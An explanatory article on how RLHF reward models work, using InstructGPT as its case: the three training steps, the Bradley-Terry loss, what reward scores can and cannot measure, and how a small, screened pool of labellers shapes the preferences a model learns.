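# Reward models in RLHF: how a few contractors' preferences become a fixed proxy for answer quality

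## How InstructGPT turned ratings into training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. For language models, paid workers called labellers compare answers that a model has written, and a separate reward model learns from their choices to give any answer a numerical score. Further training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. During this last stage, researchers call the language model the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves through trial and reward.

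OpenAI announced InstructGPT, its first product built this way, in January 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how it worked. The company hired about 40 contractors as labellers. Later that year it released ChatGPT, which it trained with the same methods but slightly different data collection. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats InstructGPT's three steps as the canonical recipe. Developers now combine RLHF with newer techniques, such as reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer.

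### Why a text predictor does not reliably follow instructions

InstructGPT began as GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in text from the internet. It writes by predicting a token, adding it to the text and predicting again. When given a request, it continues the text in a likely way, and the most likely continuation may not be an answer. Fortune (2022) gave the example of asking GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. The model might well write more requests of the same kind, about climate change or the big bang, because a line like that could easily come from a list. When Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 what a list in a piece of code was for, it produced four multiple-choice options instead of an answer.

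Making the model bigger does not fix this. Llama 3.1 405B Base has more than twice as many parameters (adjustable internal numbers) as GPT-3. In Lambert's example, it continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a note about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has had RLHF and similar training, gives the name and the dates of the two terms, then stops.

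GPT-3 often contained the knowledge needed to answer a question, and users could get the answer by adding to the prompt, for instance with several worked examples of questions and answers. But Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that predicting the next word is "very different" from doing what a user wants.

InstructGPT first trains the model to imitate good answers written by people. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes the limits of this approach for summaries. The training objective doesn't distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice of a different synonym. It also pushes the model to imitate the poor examples in the data along with the good ones. It would be better to train for quality directly, which requires a way to measure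 it.

Nobody knows how to write down a measure of answer quality. In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but many tasks have nothing equivalent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. An engineer could write a simple formula over the robot's sensor readings, but the robot would often satisfy the formula without doing what anyone wanted. People can still recognise whether the table is clean.

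The quality of text is also hard to score automatically. Researchers on summarisation had long used ROUGE, which scores a summary by how much its wording overlaps with a summary written by a person, but critics had found that it tracks human judgements poorly. Stiennon and colleagues found that people preferred summaries from a model trained on predicted human preferences to those from a model trained on ROUGE. An answer key would not have helped OpenAI much either, because by its labellers' count about 57% of customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% for classification or question answering. According to *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI used human preferences partly because its aims were complex and subjective, and simple automatic metrics did not fully capture them.

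### The three steps

OpenAI used a different set of prompts for each step. Labellers wrote some of the prompts, and the rest came from customers who had tried early InstructGPT models in the Playground, a web page for experimenting with OpenAI's models.

| Step | Prompts written by labellers | Prompts from customers | Total for training | What labellers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Example answers | 11,295 | 1,430 | about 13,000 | a written answer |
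| 2. Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | about 33,000 | a ranking of several answers |
| 3. Training the policy | none | 31,144 | about 31,000 | nothing |

An invented prompt shows what happens at each step: "Explain to a seven-year-old why the sea is salty."

In step 1, a labeller writes a good answer to the prompt, such as "Rain washes tiny bits of salt out of rocks, and rivers carry them to the sea. The sun dries up some of the water, but the salt stays behind." OpenAI then trained GPT-3 on thousands of these pairs of prompts and answers. The model still learned to predict the next token, but the text was now always a request followed by a suitable answer. Labellers had to write most of the prompts because people using the ordinary GPT-3 seldom sent plain instructions, and OpenAI needed some to start the process. The resulting model, which we call the starting model, answers the question about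 the sea instead of adding more questions to it.

It does not answer the same way every time, since a language model draws each token partly at random. Step 2 makes use of this. For each prompt OpenAI collected between four and nine answers, mostly from models trained as in step 1, and showed them to a labeller. Suppose there are four answers about the sea:

- A explains rocks and rivers in short words.
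- B is correct but full of sodium and chloride ions.
- C cheerfully reports that whales cry salty tears.
- D is correct and goes on for a page.

The labeller gives each answer a mark from 1 to 7, fills in a checklist of faults, and then ranks the whole set, perhaps A, D, B, C. OpenAI trained the reward model only on the rankings. A ranking of four answers contains six comparisons (A over D, A over B and so on) and a ranking of nine contains 36, so there are roughly ten times as many comparisons as prompts. OpenAI discarded ties. It used comparisons because Christiano and colleagues had found that people compare two things much more consistently than they give absolute marks.

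OpenAI built the reward model from a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, replacing its last layer, which normally produces probabilities for the next token, with one that produces a single number. Training adjusts the model so that the answer the labeller preferred in each comparison tends to get the higher number. The trained model can score any answer to any prompt, including answers no labeller has seen. For example, it might give answer A 1.2 and the whale story −0.8.

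Labellers take no part in step 3. The policy, which begins as a copy of the starting model, receives a prompt from the third set and writes an answer. The reward model scores the answer, and nobody checks whether a labeller would have agreed. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. If the question about the sea comes up and the policy writes something close to answer A, the high score makes similar answers more likely next time. OpenAI ran 256,000 of these rounds, about eight for each prompt. The practical reason for using a reward model is that having people judge every one of those answers would have been slow and expensive. In their own experiments, Christiano and colleagues estimated that learning a separate reward model cut the human feedback needed by a factor of roughly a thousand.

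The training algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), comes from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO alternates between collecting a batch of answers from the current policy and adjusting the policy on that batch. Once an adjustment has made a choice about 20% more or less likely than before (the setting OpenAI used), the algorithm stops rewarding further change in that direction, which limits how much a few unusual scores can change the model in one update.

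Many small updates can still add up to a large change. OpenAI therefore subtracted from each score a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's answers have moved from those of the starting model. If the policy has become a thousand times more likely than the starting model to write a particular answer, the penalty lowers that answer's score by about 0.14. As Stiennon and colleagues had explained for summaries, the penalty is meant to keep the policy from learning to produce answers very different from those the reward model saw in training.

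Policies trained only on the scores got worse at some public tests of reading comprehension and translation, so OpenAI mixed some ordinary next-token training on GPT-3's original data into step 3. This reversed most of the decline, and the InstructGPT results below are for models trained with the mixture.

### Where the method came from

Little of this was new in 2022. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues asked people to choose between pairs of one- or two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. With 900 choices, made in under an hour, they taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which nobody had a reward formula. Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, using PPO and a KL penalty as InstructGPT later did. About 5,000 comparisons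 were enough to make the model continue stories in a requested style. Summarising was harder. After 60,000 comparisons, the models had become what the researchers called "smart copiers", which lifted whole sentences from the source. One explanation they offered was that some labellers checked for copying as a quick way to judge accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues later kept in much closer contact with their labellers and got better summaries. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to those written by the original Reddit posters 61% of the time, against 43% for a model about ten times larger that had only been trained to imitate human summaries. InstructGPT applied the same procedure to the full range of customers' requests.

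### What the labellers preferred

To test InstructGPT, OpenAI used prompts from customers who had not contributed to the training data, and asked labellers which model's answer they preferred. With both models at 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85 ± 3% of comparisons. They still preferred InstructGPT in 71 ± 4% of comparisons when GPT-3 was given a prompt with worked examples. The labellers also preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The additional training took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. OpenAI suggested that this training mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had.

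These are large effects on labellers' preferences, which the training also aimed to satisfy. Ziegler and colleagues had already called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of people who trained it. A good result shows that the model has fitted those people's judgements, but the judgements may not capture what one really cares about. OpenAI repeated the test with labellers who had produced none of the training data. They preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original group did, so the model had not merely picked up that group's quirks. The more general worry remains, because the new labellers were contractors from the same two suppliers.

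Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure aligns GPT-3 to "the stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of "human values". They did not claim that their labellers, their customers or they themselves were the right people to ask.

Those preferences reached the policy in step 3 only through the reward model. For the question about the sea, the policy received a number such as 1.2, without any labeller's ranking or the reason for it.

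## What a reward model's score measures

A reward model's score, such as 1.2, is meaningful only when compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt. The difference between the two scores predicts how often a labeller would choose one answer over the other.

### From two scores to a prediction

The prediction comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives every item a strength, as if the items were players in a tournament, and the chance that one beats another depends only on the difference between their strengths. For answers, the strength is the score:

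`P(labeller chooses answer 1 over answer 2) = σ(score of answer 1 − score of answer 2)`

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Suppose that, for the question about the salty sea, the reward model gives 1.2 to answer A (rocks and rivers in short words) and 0.4 to answer D (correct, but a page long). The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the predicted chance that a labeller would choose A over D is 69%. The whale story scores −0.8, which is 2 below A, so the predicted chance that a labeller would choose A over the whale story is 88%. If two answers have equal scores, the chance is 50%. The difference in scores is the natural logarithm of the predicted odds, so a difference of 0.8 means odds of about 2.2 to 1.

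*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the formula by assuming that each person's judgement reflects a fixed gap in quality plus random noise with a logistic distribution. A labeller might prefer D because she thinks a curious child deserves the whole story, but the Bradley-Terry model treats her choice as random noise around A's higher score.

### How training sets the scores

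Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the labellers' rankings as well as possible. The loss is the number that measures the misfit, and training tries to make it small. Ouyang and colleagues used this one:

`loss(θ) = −1/(K choose 2) × E[ log σ( r_θ(x, y_w) − r_θ(x, y_l) ) ]`

- x is the prompt, y_w the answer the labeller preferred (w for winner) and y_l the other one (l for loser).
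- r_θ(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, and θ stands for all the adjustable numbers inside the reward model.
- σ(…) is therefore the probability that the model gave to the choice the labeller really made.
- The logarithm and the minus sign turn that probability into a penalty, which is close to 0 after a confident correct prediction and very large after a confident wrong one.
- E means the average over the whole dataset of comparisons.
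- K is the number of answers in a ranking, and "K choose 2", or K(K − 1)/2, is the number of pairs in it.

If the labeller ranked A above D, the penalty is −log 0.69, or 0.37. If she ranked D above A, it is 1.17. Training raises the score of the answer she chose relative to the other, and the adjustment is larger if she chose D, which the model had rated less likely. If labellers saw many similar pairs and chose the answer resembling A 69 times in 100, the average penalty would be smallest at a score difference of 0.8.

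The six pairs in a ranking of four answers, or the 36 in a ranking of nine, are not independent evidence, because they all come from one person's reading of one set of answers. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass: it fitted the training rankings too closely and predicted new ones less well. Each answer in a set of nine takes part in eight comparisons, so it could have been used in eight separate updates.

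They instead kept all the pairs from one ranking in a single update. This eliminated the overfitting and greatly improved predictions on new comparisons. It also took less compute, because the model processed each of the nine answers only once rather than once for every pair it appeared in. Dividing the loss by the number of pairs keeps a ranking of nine answers from outweighing a ranking of four just because it contains more pairs.

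### No zero, no unit, no "both are bad"

Adding 5 to both scores in the example makes them 6.2 and 5.4, but the difference is still 0.8 and the prediction is still 69%. The loss is also unchanged, so training does not push the model toward one pair of scores over the other.

The constant can differ from prompt to prompt. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) proves this briefly. If the score of every answer to prompt x rises by the same amount c(x), that amount cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so the predicted choices and rankings within the prompt don't change. Comparing answers about the sea with each other therefore cannot show whether they are better or worse than answers about income tax.

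The zero point of the scale has to be chosen. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) sets it by making all the strengths add up to zero. OpenAI shifted all of its reward model's scores by a single constant so that the example answers written by labellers averaged 0. A score of 0 therefore marks the average of those examples over many prompts, not the point at which an answer becomes acceptable.

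The difference between two answers' scores reflects how reliably labellers choose one over the other, not how much better it is. Suppose two answers about the sea are identical except that one misspells "salt" throughout. Nearly all labellers would pick the correctly spelled one, so the scores could differ by 3 or more, although the error matters little. Two answers about a drug dose might differ in a way that could hurt someone but that few labellers would notice, so their scores could be almost equal.

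Scores carry some information across prompts, even though the loss doesn't require it. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski pooled answers to 378 prompts, selected the 30% with the highest scores and looked up how helpful human raters had found them on a scale from 0 to 4. They then subtracted from each score the average score of some reference answers to the same prompt, which doesn't change the rankings within a prompt, and selected the top 30% again. For three reward models trained on comparisons, the newly selected answers were rated 0.15 to 0.33 points less helpful, so the subtraction had removed useful information.

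But this information is unreliable. On a second dataset, between 34% and 64% of the variation in six reward models' scores was between prompts, while the human ratings varied very little between prompts. Training on the ratings themselves would stop a model from freely shifting all its scores for a prompt, because the shift would move them away from the ratings.

A comparison also cannot record that both answers are bad. If all four answers about the sea were wrong, the labeller could still rank them, and the ranking would yield six comparisons like any others. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, has a "both are bad" button. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million votes from 2023 and 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed over time. Visitors chose "both are bad" in about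 17% of those votes.

Comparisons still have an advantage, which the same votes illustrate. In fourteen pairs of models that visitors judged often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The models were the same, so visitors had either become harder to please or begun to bring harder prompts, though the rise remained after the researchers controlled for prompts. The stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. Because a reward model trained on comparisons has no standard of acceptability, it isn't affected when people's standards drift.

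Labellers judged each answer in absolute terms, marking it from 1 to 7 and checking it for faults such as "Hallucination" and "Gives harmful advice", but the loss uses only their rankings. If a labeller gives all four answers 2 out of 7 and flags the best of them as a hallucination, the reward model is trained on the same order, A, D, B, C, as if she had given them all high marks and no flags. A fault lowers an answer's score only if it led a labeller to rank that answer lower. OpenAI also dropped tied pairs from training, although the labelling interface encouraged ties between answers of similar quality.

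### What the user wanted and what the model predicts

A reward model's scores predict which answer a labeller would choose. This prediction can differ from the labeller's actual choice, which can differ from what the labeller thought the user wanted, which can in turn differ from what the user wanted. People often describe the score as "human preference", which conflates all four.

Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT, "Why is it important to eat socks after meditating?" It replied that there was no clear answer, then listed theories, some of which it attributed to experts. A labeller might have to compare that reply with a hypothetical one, "It isn't. Did you mean wearing socks?"

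The user may have been testing whether the model would go along with nonsense, may have wanted a joke, or may have mistyped.

**What the labeller thought.** The labeller sees the prompt but not the setting it came from. OpenAI asked labellers to infer the user's intention and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the guess could be wrong. Our labeller might take the question as a sincere one from somebody confused, when the user wanted a joke.

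**What the labeller chose.** A labeller's choice depends on the options and the criteria as well as on their guess. OpenAI instructed its labellers to reward "epistemic humility" (admitting uncertainty). A labeller in a hurry might credit InstructGPT's reply for its cautious tone. If the plain reply were missing and every available answer accepted the premise, the choice would show only which was least bad.

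An annotator's choice may not reflect a settled preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions without holding an opinion, or formed one on the spot based on how the question was asked. When they removed the least consistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on what was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Their argument is stronger for questions about values than for questions like whether a child could follow an explanation of salt.

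Even if our labeller chooses the plain reply, the reward model may score the hedged one higher, because its prediction draws on every ranking in the training data. OpenAI's researchers believed that few of the training prompts had false premises. They also suspected that labellers tended to favour hedged answers and that the reward model had learned this tendency. InstructGPT hedged on easy questions too. When asked what happens to a pumpkin hit by a fast cannonball, it began by saying that nobody could predict this accurately.

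Ouyang and colleagues thought that deliberately collecting prompts of this kind would greatly reduce both faults. Doing so would help with the reward model's predictions, but a labeller still wouldn't know what the user had in mind.

### Which features predict the choices

A score comes without a reason, but researchers can look for features of answers that predict which ones people prefer. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, did this with PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 participants rated answers from 21 language models on a scale from 1 to 100. They compared answers to the same prompt and allowed for which model had written each one. Of the twelve features they measured, length predicted the ratings best:

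| Feature of the answer | Change in rating for one standard deviation more |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.6 points |
| Similarity in meaning to the prompt | +3.7 |
| Lists and headings | +1.9 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.1 |
| Words of caution | about 0 |

Before the conversations, participants said how much they cared about qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety, but nobody asked them about length or formatting. They also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. Perhaps the longer answers did contain more information, or perhaps their length only made them seem to; we cannot tell which from the ratings alone. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) presents a method for removing the influence of length but says that some of this influence may reflect a real preference, since people often value detail and sometimes ask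 for it.

Still, the longest answer does not always win. In PRISM, which model wrote an answer and where it appeared on the screen explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation, and adding all twelve features raised this only to 25.6%. In *PIKA* (2025), a reward model picked from five answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The chosen answers were on average 7.5% longer than the rejected ones. The model picked the longest answer 31% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance.

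Features can also matter more together than separately. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) uses HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons published by the AI company Anthropic. Length, toxicity, signs of refusal and similarity to the prompt each had a weak effect alone. Giving reward models all four as extra inputs improved their predictions from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

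Studies like these test features that researchers chose beforehand. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead derived the features from the data. They converted both answers in each comparison into lists of numbers representing their meaning and subtracted one list from the other. A small neural network then broke these differences down into 32 recurring components for each dataset, and a language model described each component in words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers then measured how much each component changed an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

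*Feedback Forensics* (2025) distinguishes the preferences a dataset can measure from those its labellers express. If two answers are equally formal, choosing between them doesn't show whether the labeller prefers formality. In the paper's analysis, structured formatting was a relevant difference in 71% of pairs from general arena data but in only 20% of pairs from PRISM. A reward model trained on PRISM would therefore have far fewer chances to learn whether people like bullet points.

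The preferences people express also vary a good deal. In votes from Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points, and refusing the request lowered it by 31. In the Community Alignment dataset, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered it by 48 points. Flippant jokes helped on Reddit but hurt in HH-RLHF. Movva and colleagues excluded most questions with an objectively correct answer, such as mathematics, from these figures. On the remaining questions, their features recovered about two-thirds of a full reward model's advantage over guessing, although a typical pair of answers involved only four of them.

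The features only correlate with preferences, so the obvious explanation for one can be wrong. Answers in Community Alignment that stressed environmental sustainability lost 34 points, although three-quarters of the labellers placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The researchers read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to those conversations. A reward model could still learn to penalise answers that stress it, even for prompts where it matters.

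Changing the labels gives more direct evidence that the choices drive the scores. Arena voters often preferred an answer that complied with a harmful request to one that refused. Movva and colleagues swapped the winner and loser in 1,000 such comparisons and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a benchmark of safe and unsafe answers rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and its performance elsewhere did not suffer.

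### The model underneath

A reward model's scores also reflect the language model it was built from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked for the greatest thing ever in one word and had each model score possible replies. Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about agency, meaning individual goals and achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma favoured words about communion, meaning relationships with others, such as "love" and "friends". The pattern held across 27 wordings of the question and reversed across 27 more that asked for the worst thing.

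Those ten models came from several developers, so differences in training data might have caused the gap. To check, Christian and colleagues trained their own pairs of reward models, one from a small Llama and one from a small Gemma, on identical comparisons with identical settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early, levelled off about a third of the way through training and never closed. They found the same leaning in the Llama and Gemma language models before any reward training.

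More data reduced the difference between Llama and Gemma, but in runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, it took roughly 100,000 to overcome most of it. A third family, Alibaba's Qwen, leaned even more towards communion, and the gap between it and Llama remained at the largest amount of data tested. A striking gap also remained between two published reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers had used a method designed to preserve some of the original language model's abilities, which may also have preserved its leanings. Most of the evidence comes from one-word answers, so the effect may differ in size for longer answers, such as a page of advice.

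The result makes sense because the loss constrains scores only through the pairs that labellers ranked. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, points out that if every rejected answer is obviously bad, the reward model may learn a crude preference about format or refusals and nothing subtle about truthfulness. When the comparisons constrain the scores only loosely, the scores can depend more on what the language model learned earlier.

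OpenAI built its reward model on a GPT-3 that it had first trained on public question-answering datasets. It got similar results starting from plain GPT-3 or from a model trained on the labellers' example answers. All three starting models were versions of GPT-3, so this test could not reveal a bias they shared. InstructGPT used about 300,000 comparisons, more than the 100,000 that mostly closed the gap between Llama and Gemma. But a single ranking could produce up to 36 of InstructGPT's comparisons, so the two numbers are hard to compare.

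The score can fairly be called "the labellers' view" for the kinds of prompts and answers that the labellers ranked often, if "view" means a prediction of which answer they would pick. In OpenAI's tests, reward models predicted the choices of the labellers whose rankings they were trained on 72% of the time, about as often as two labellers agreed. But that figure is an average dominated by common cases. The ten reward models that Christian and colleagues examined had all done well on the same benchmark for predicting preferences, yet they still differed in how they scored love and freedom. For an unusual prompt, part of the score may come from GPT-3 rather than from any of the 40 contractors, and it isn't possible to tell from the score how large that part is.

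## Whose preferences were recorded

OpenAI hired its labellers through Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies people to label data. Customers' prompts could touch on controversial subjects, so Ouyang and colleagues wanted labellers who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful text. They gave candidates a screening test with four parts:

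- Candidates flagged sensitive passages, meaning anything likely to stir strong negative feelings, and the researchers compared the flags with their own.
- Candidates ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers compared the rankings with their own.
- Candidates wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers marked from 1 to 7.
- Candidates said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech.

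The pass marks were roughly 75% agreement on flags and on rankings, and 6 out of 7 for the written answers. The question about cultural groups had no pass mark. OpenAI could not legally hire contractors by demographic group, so it used this question to look for a team that could cover a broad range of cultural groups. The researchers then used their judgement to make the final selection from anonymised results.

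OpenAI later sent the labellers a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 of them replied. The nationality percentages (22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi, 17% American) are consistent with 18 answers: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans, and one each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. About three quarters of the respondents were under 35, none was 65 or over, and nearly nine in ten had a degree. Ouyang and colleagues describe their labellers as mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia, which matches the survey only if Bangladesh counts as Southeast Asian. About half the team didn't reply, so the makeup of the full team may have been different.

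The researchers kept the team of labellers small to allow "high-bandwidth communication" with people who did the work full-time and could ask about hard cases in a shared chat room. They had some reason to value such communication, since the earlier work on summaries had gone better once researchers stayed in close contact with labellers.

The preferences of researchers and customers mattered as well as those of the labellers. The researchers wrote the labelling instructions and settled the hard cases. Customers supplied most of the prompts for the reward model. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that had begun with its own employees. At least 96% of the prompts were in English.

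### Selecting for agreement

Half of the screening test measured how often a candidate's judgments matched the researchers'. This is a sensible way to remove careless people, since a candidate who picks the whale story as the best explanation of why the sea is salty probably wasn't reading carefully. But it also removes attentive people with different tastes, such as someone who sees nothing offensive in a political joke that the researchers flagged.

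An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose half the candidates share the researchers' taste and agree with them on 80% of comparisons. The other half are just as careful but have a different taste, and agree on 65%. On a test of 50 comparisons with a firm pass mark of 75%, about 81% of the first half and 7% of the second would pass, so about 92% of those who pass would share the researchers' taste. OpenAI's pass marks were soft and it also considered other things, so the real effect may have been much weaker, but it would have been in the same direction.

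Magee, Arora and Munn (2022) give a critical reading of InstructGPT in *Structured Like a Language Model*, drawing on psychoanalysis and media studies. They argue that the researchers' judgements pass to the contractors through selection and instruction, and from the contractors to the model. They also liken the training of the model to the treatment of the contractors, whom OpenAI tested against its own answers and then corrected.

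Agreement can also rise after hiring. *BeaverTails* (2023), which presents a dataset of human judgements for making language models safer, describes 70 full-time crowdworkers whose agreement rate in quality checks rose from 60–70% to 88–92% over two months. The researchers accepted a batch of labels only if agreement on the inspected part reached 90%. Early on, the researchers and crowdworkers disagreed about how an AI assistant should handle subjects like gun control, and about whether a harmless answer also had to be correct. The researchers blamed overly simple criteria and revised them, which raised agreement by about 15%. Some of the improvement must have come from clearer questions, but a labeller who moves towards the researchers' view on gun control has not necessarily become more accurate.

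For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic spot-checked crowdworkers' writing instead of selecting workers by agreement. The researchers guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations with the model would also judge its answers well. They largely left the workers to decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. When the researchers later compared their own choices with the crowdworkers', the choices matched only about 63% of the time. That could reflect more variety of taste, more carelessness or both, and the agreement rate alone isn't enough to determine which.

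### Many comparisons, few people

The InstructGPT reward model learned from about 33,000 rankings by 40 labellers, an average of more than 800 each. These rankings provide plenty of evidence about the labellers' own preferences, but much weaker evidence about anyone else's.

Suppose that 60% of some population prefers answers with a certain trait, say a friendly opening line, and 40% prefers answers without it. Draw 40 people at random, and let each of them always choose according to taste. The share of the pool that prefers the trait will average 60%, but it will vary from one draw to another. The standard error, which measures the typical size of that variation, is

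`√(0.6 × 0.4 / 40) = 0.077, or 7.7 percentage points`

There is about a 7% chance that most of the pool will prefer answers without the friendly line, and a 5.5% chance of a tie. If a majority prefers answers without the line, and everyone labels the same amount, the reward model will learn to give answers with it lower scores.

More comparisons from the same people don't help. Someone who dislikes friendly openings will reject them the first time and the eight-hundredth time. Real people are less consistent than this, and repeated comparisons do average out their lapses. With n people making m comparisons each,

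`variance of the pool's average = (variance between people) / n + (variance within a person) / (n × m)`

Raising m shrinks only the part that comes from people's inconsistency. The differences between people shrink only as n grows.

| People drawn at random | Standard error | Chance of a majority the other way |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.0 points | 13% |
| 40 | 7.7 points | 7% |
| 100 | 4.9 points | 2% |
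| 1,500 | 1.3 points | practically none |

A 7% risk per trait adds up because a reward model learns many traits at once. If thirty unrelated traits each divided the population 60 to 40, a pool of 40 labellers would have a majority for the less popular side on about two of them. A random pool of 40 also has a 13% chance of containing nobody from a group that makes up 5% of the population. But a small pool is adequate where almost everyone agrees. If 95% of people prefer an answer that a seven-year-old can follow, 40 labellers will practically never have a majority against it.

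The number of people hired can also overstate the size of a pool. When Bai and colleagues reviewed their crowdworkers, roughly 20 of them had produced about 80% of the data. Even if thousands of others had produced the remaining 20%, the average preference in that dataset would have varied as much as the average of about 31 people contributing equally. (The number of equal contributors is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of everyone's shares, and twenty shares of 4% alone bring it down to about 31.) OpenAI's 40 labellers would likewise be equivalent to fewer equal contributors if some labelled much more than others.

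### Bias in larger pools

These calculations assume a random draw, but OpenAI didn't draw at random. Its labellers were people who had signed up for online work, could do it in English and had passed the screening test. Suppose only 45% of such people like friendly openings, while 60% of users do. A pool of 40 labellers would then have a majority against friendly openings about two times in three. Recruiting more of the same kind of people wouldn't correct this, because a pool of 4,000 would have that majority practically every time.

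Researchers can correct for characteristics they have measured, for instance by giving older labellers' choices more weight. This works only if the pool includes some older people and they resemble older people who don't do online labelling.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) used real ratings to test the effects of a rater group's size and composition. PRISM includes a British and an American sample that roughly match the census for age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers repeatedly drew groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people, found which of 21 language models each group rated highest, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that people liked less on average.

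The makeup of a group also affected which model it chose. Groups of 100 American men tended to choose models that were worse for the American sample as a whole than the ones mixed groups of the same size chose. Groups of 100 white Americans seemed to choose slightly better models than mixed groups, judged by the whole sample's average rating, but their choices were worse for people who weren't white. An average over everyone can hide a loss to a minority. The effects may not be the same size when training a reward model, because these groups were choosing among finished models.

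No group could have chosen well for everyone. In the American sample, participants chose even the most popular model only about 45% of the time when it appeared with three others. Ouyang and colleagues had acknowledged that it is impossible to train one system that fits everyone's preferences at once.

### The tests on other labellers

Ouyang and colleagues checked in two ways whether their results depended on the particular people they had hired. First, they repeated the GPT-3 comparison with held-out labellers, who had supplied no training data and liked InstructGPT about as much as the original team did. These labellers came from the same two suppliers but had not taken the screening test, so selection for agreement with the researchers can't explain why they liked InstructGPT. They also agreed with each other slightly more often than the screened labellers did, so the screening had not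 made the original team unusually uniform.

But a comparison with GPT-3 isn't very demanding. GPT-3 often failed to answer the question, and people with different tastes could agree that an answer is better than a list of further questions. They might still disagree about whether the answer should be cautious or blunt, or how it should treat religion. The researchers called the experiment preliminary and said more work was needed on broader groups of users and on prompts where people disagree.

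The other check tested the reward model directly. The researchers divided the labellers into five groups with roughly equal amounts of data, trained a reward model on four groups and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until each group had been left out once. The models predicted the choices of the left-out labellers with 69.6 ± 0.9% accuracy, against 72.4 ± 0.4% for labellers in the groups they were trained on. (An appendix swaps the two figures, apparently by mistake.) Guessing would get 50%, so the models kept about seven-eighths of their advantage over guessing on new labellers.

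This is good evidence that the reward model learned more than the habits of a few individuals. But the test can't detect a preference that all five groups share. If nearly all 40 contractors liked cautious answers and most users didn't, a model trained on any four groups would score cautious answers higher, and the fifth group's choices would match those scores.

The average can also hide failures on the prompts where people differ most. Labellers marked 7.7% of the reward model's training prompts as requests for opinionated content and 1.1% as requests for moral judgement. If a reward model did no better than chance at predicting new people's choices on every request for opinionated content, but as well as before on everything else, its overall accuracy would fall by only about 1.7 points, less than the 2.8-point drop the researchers observed. We don't know which prompts the observed drop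 came from.

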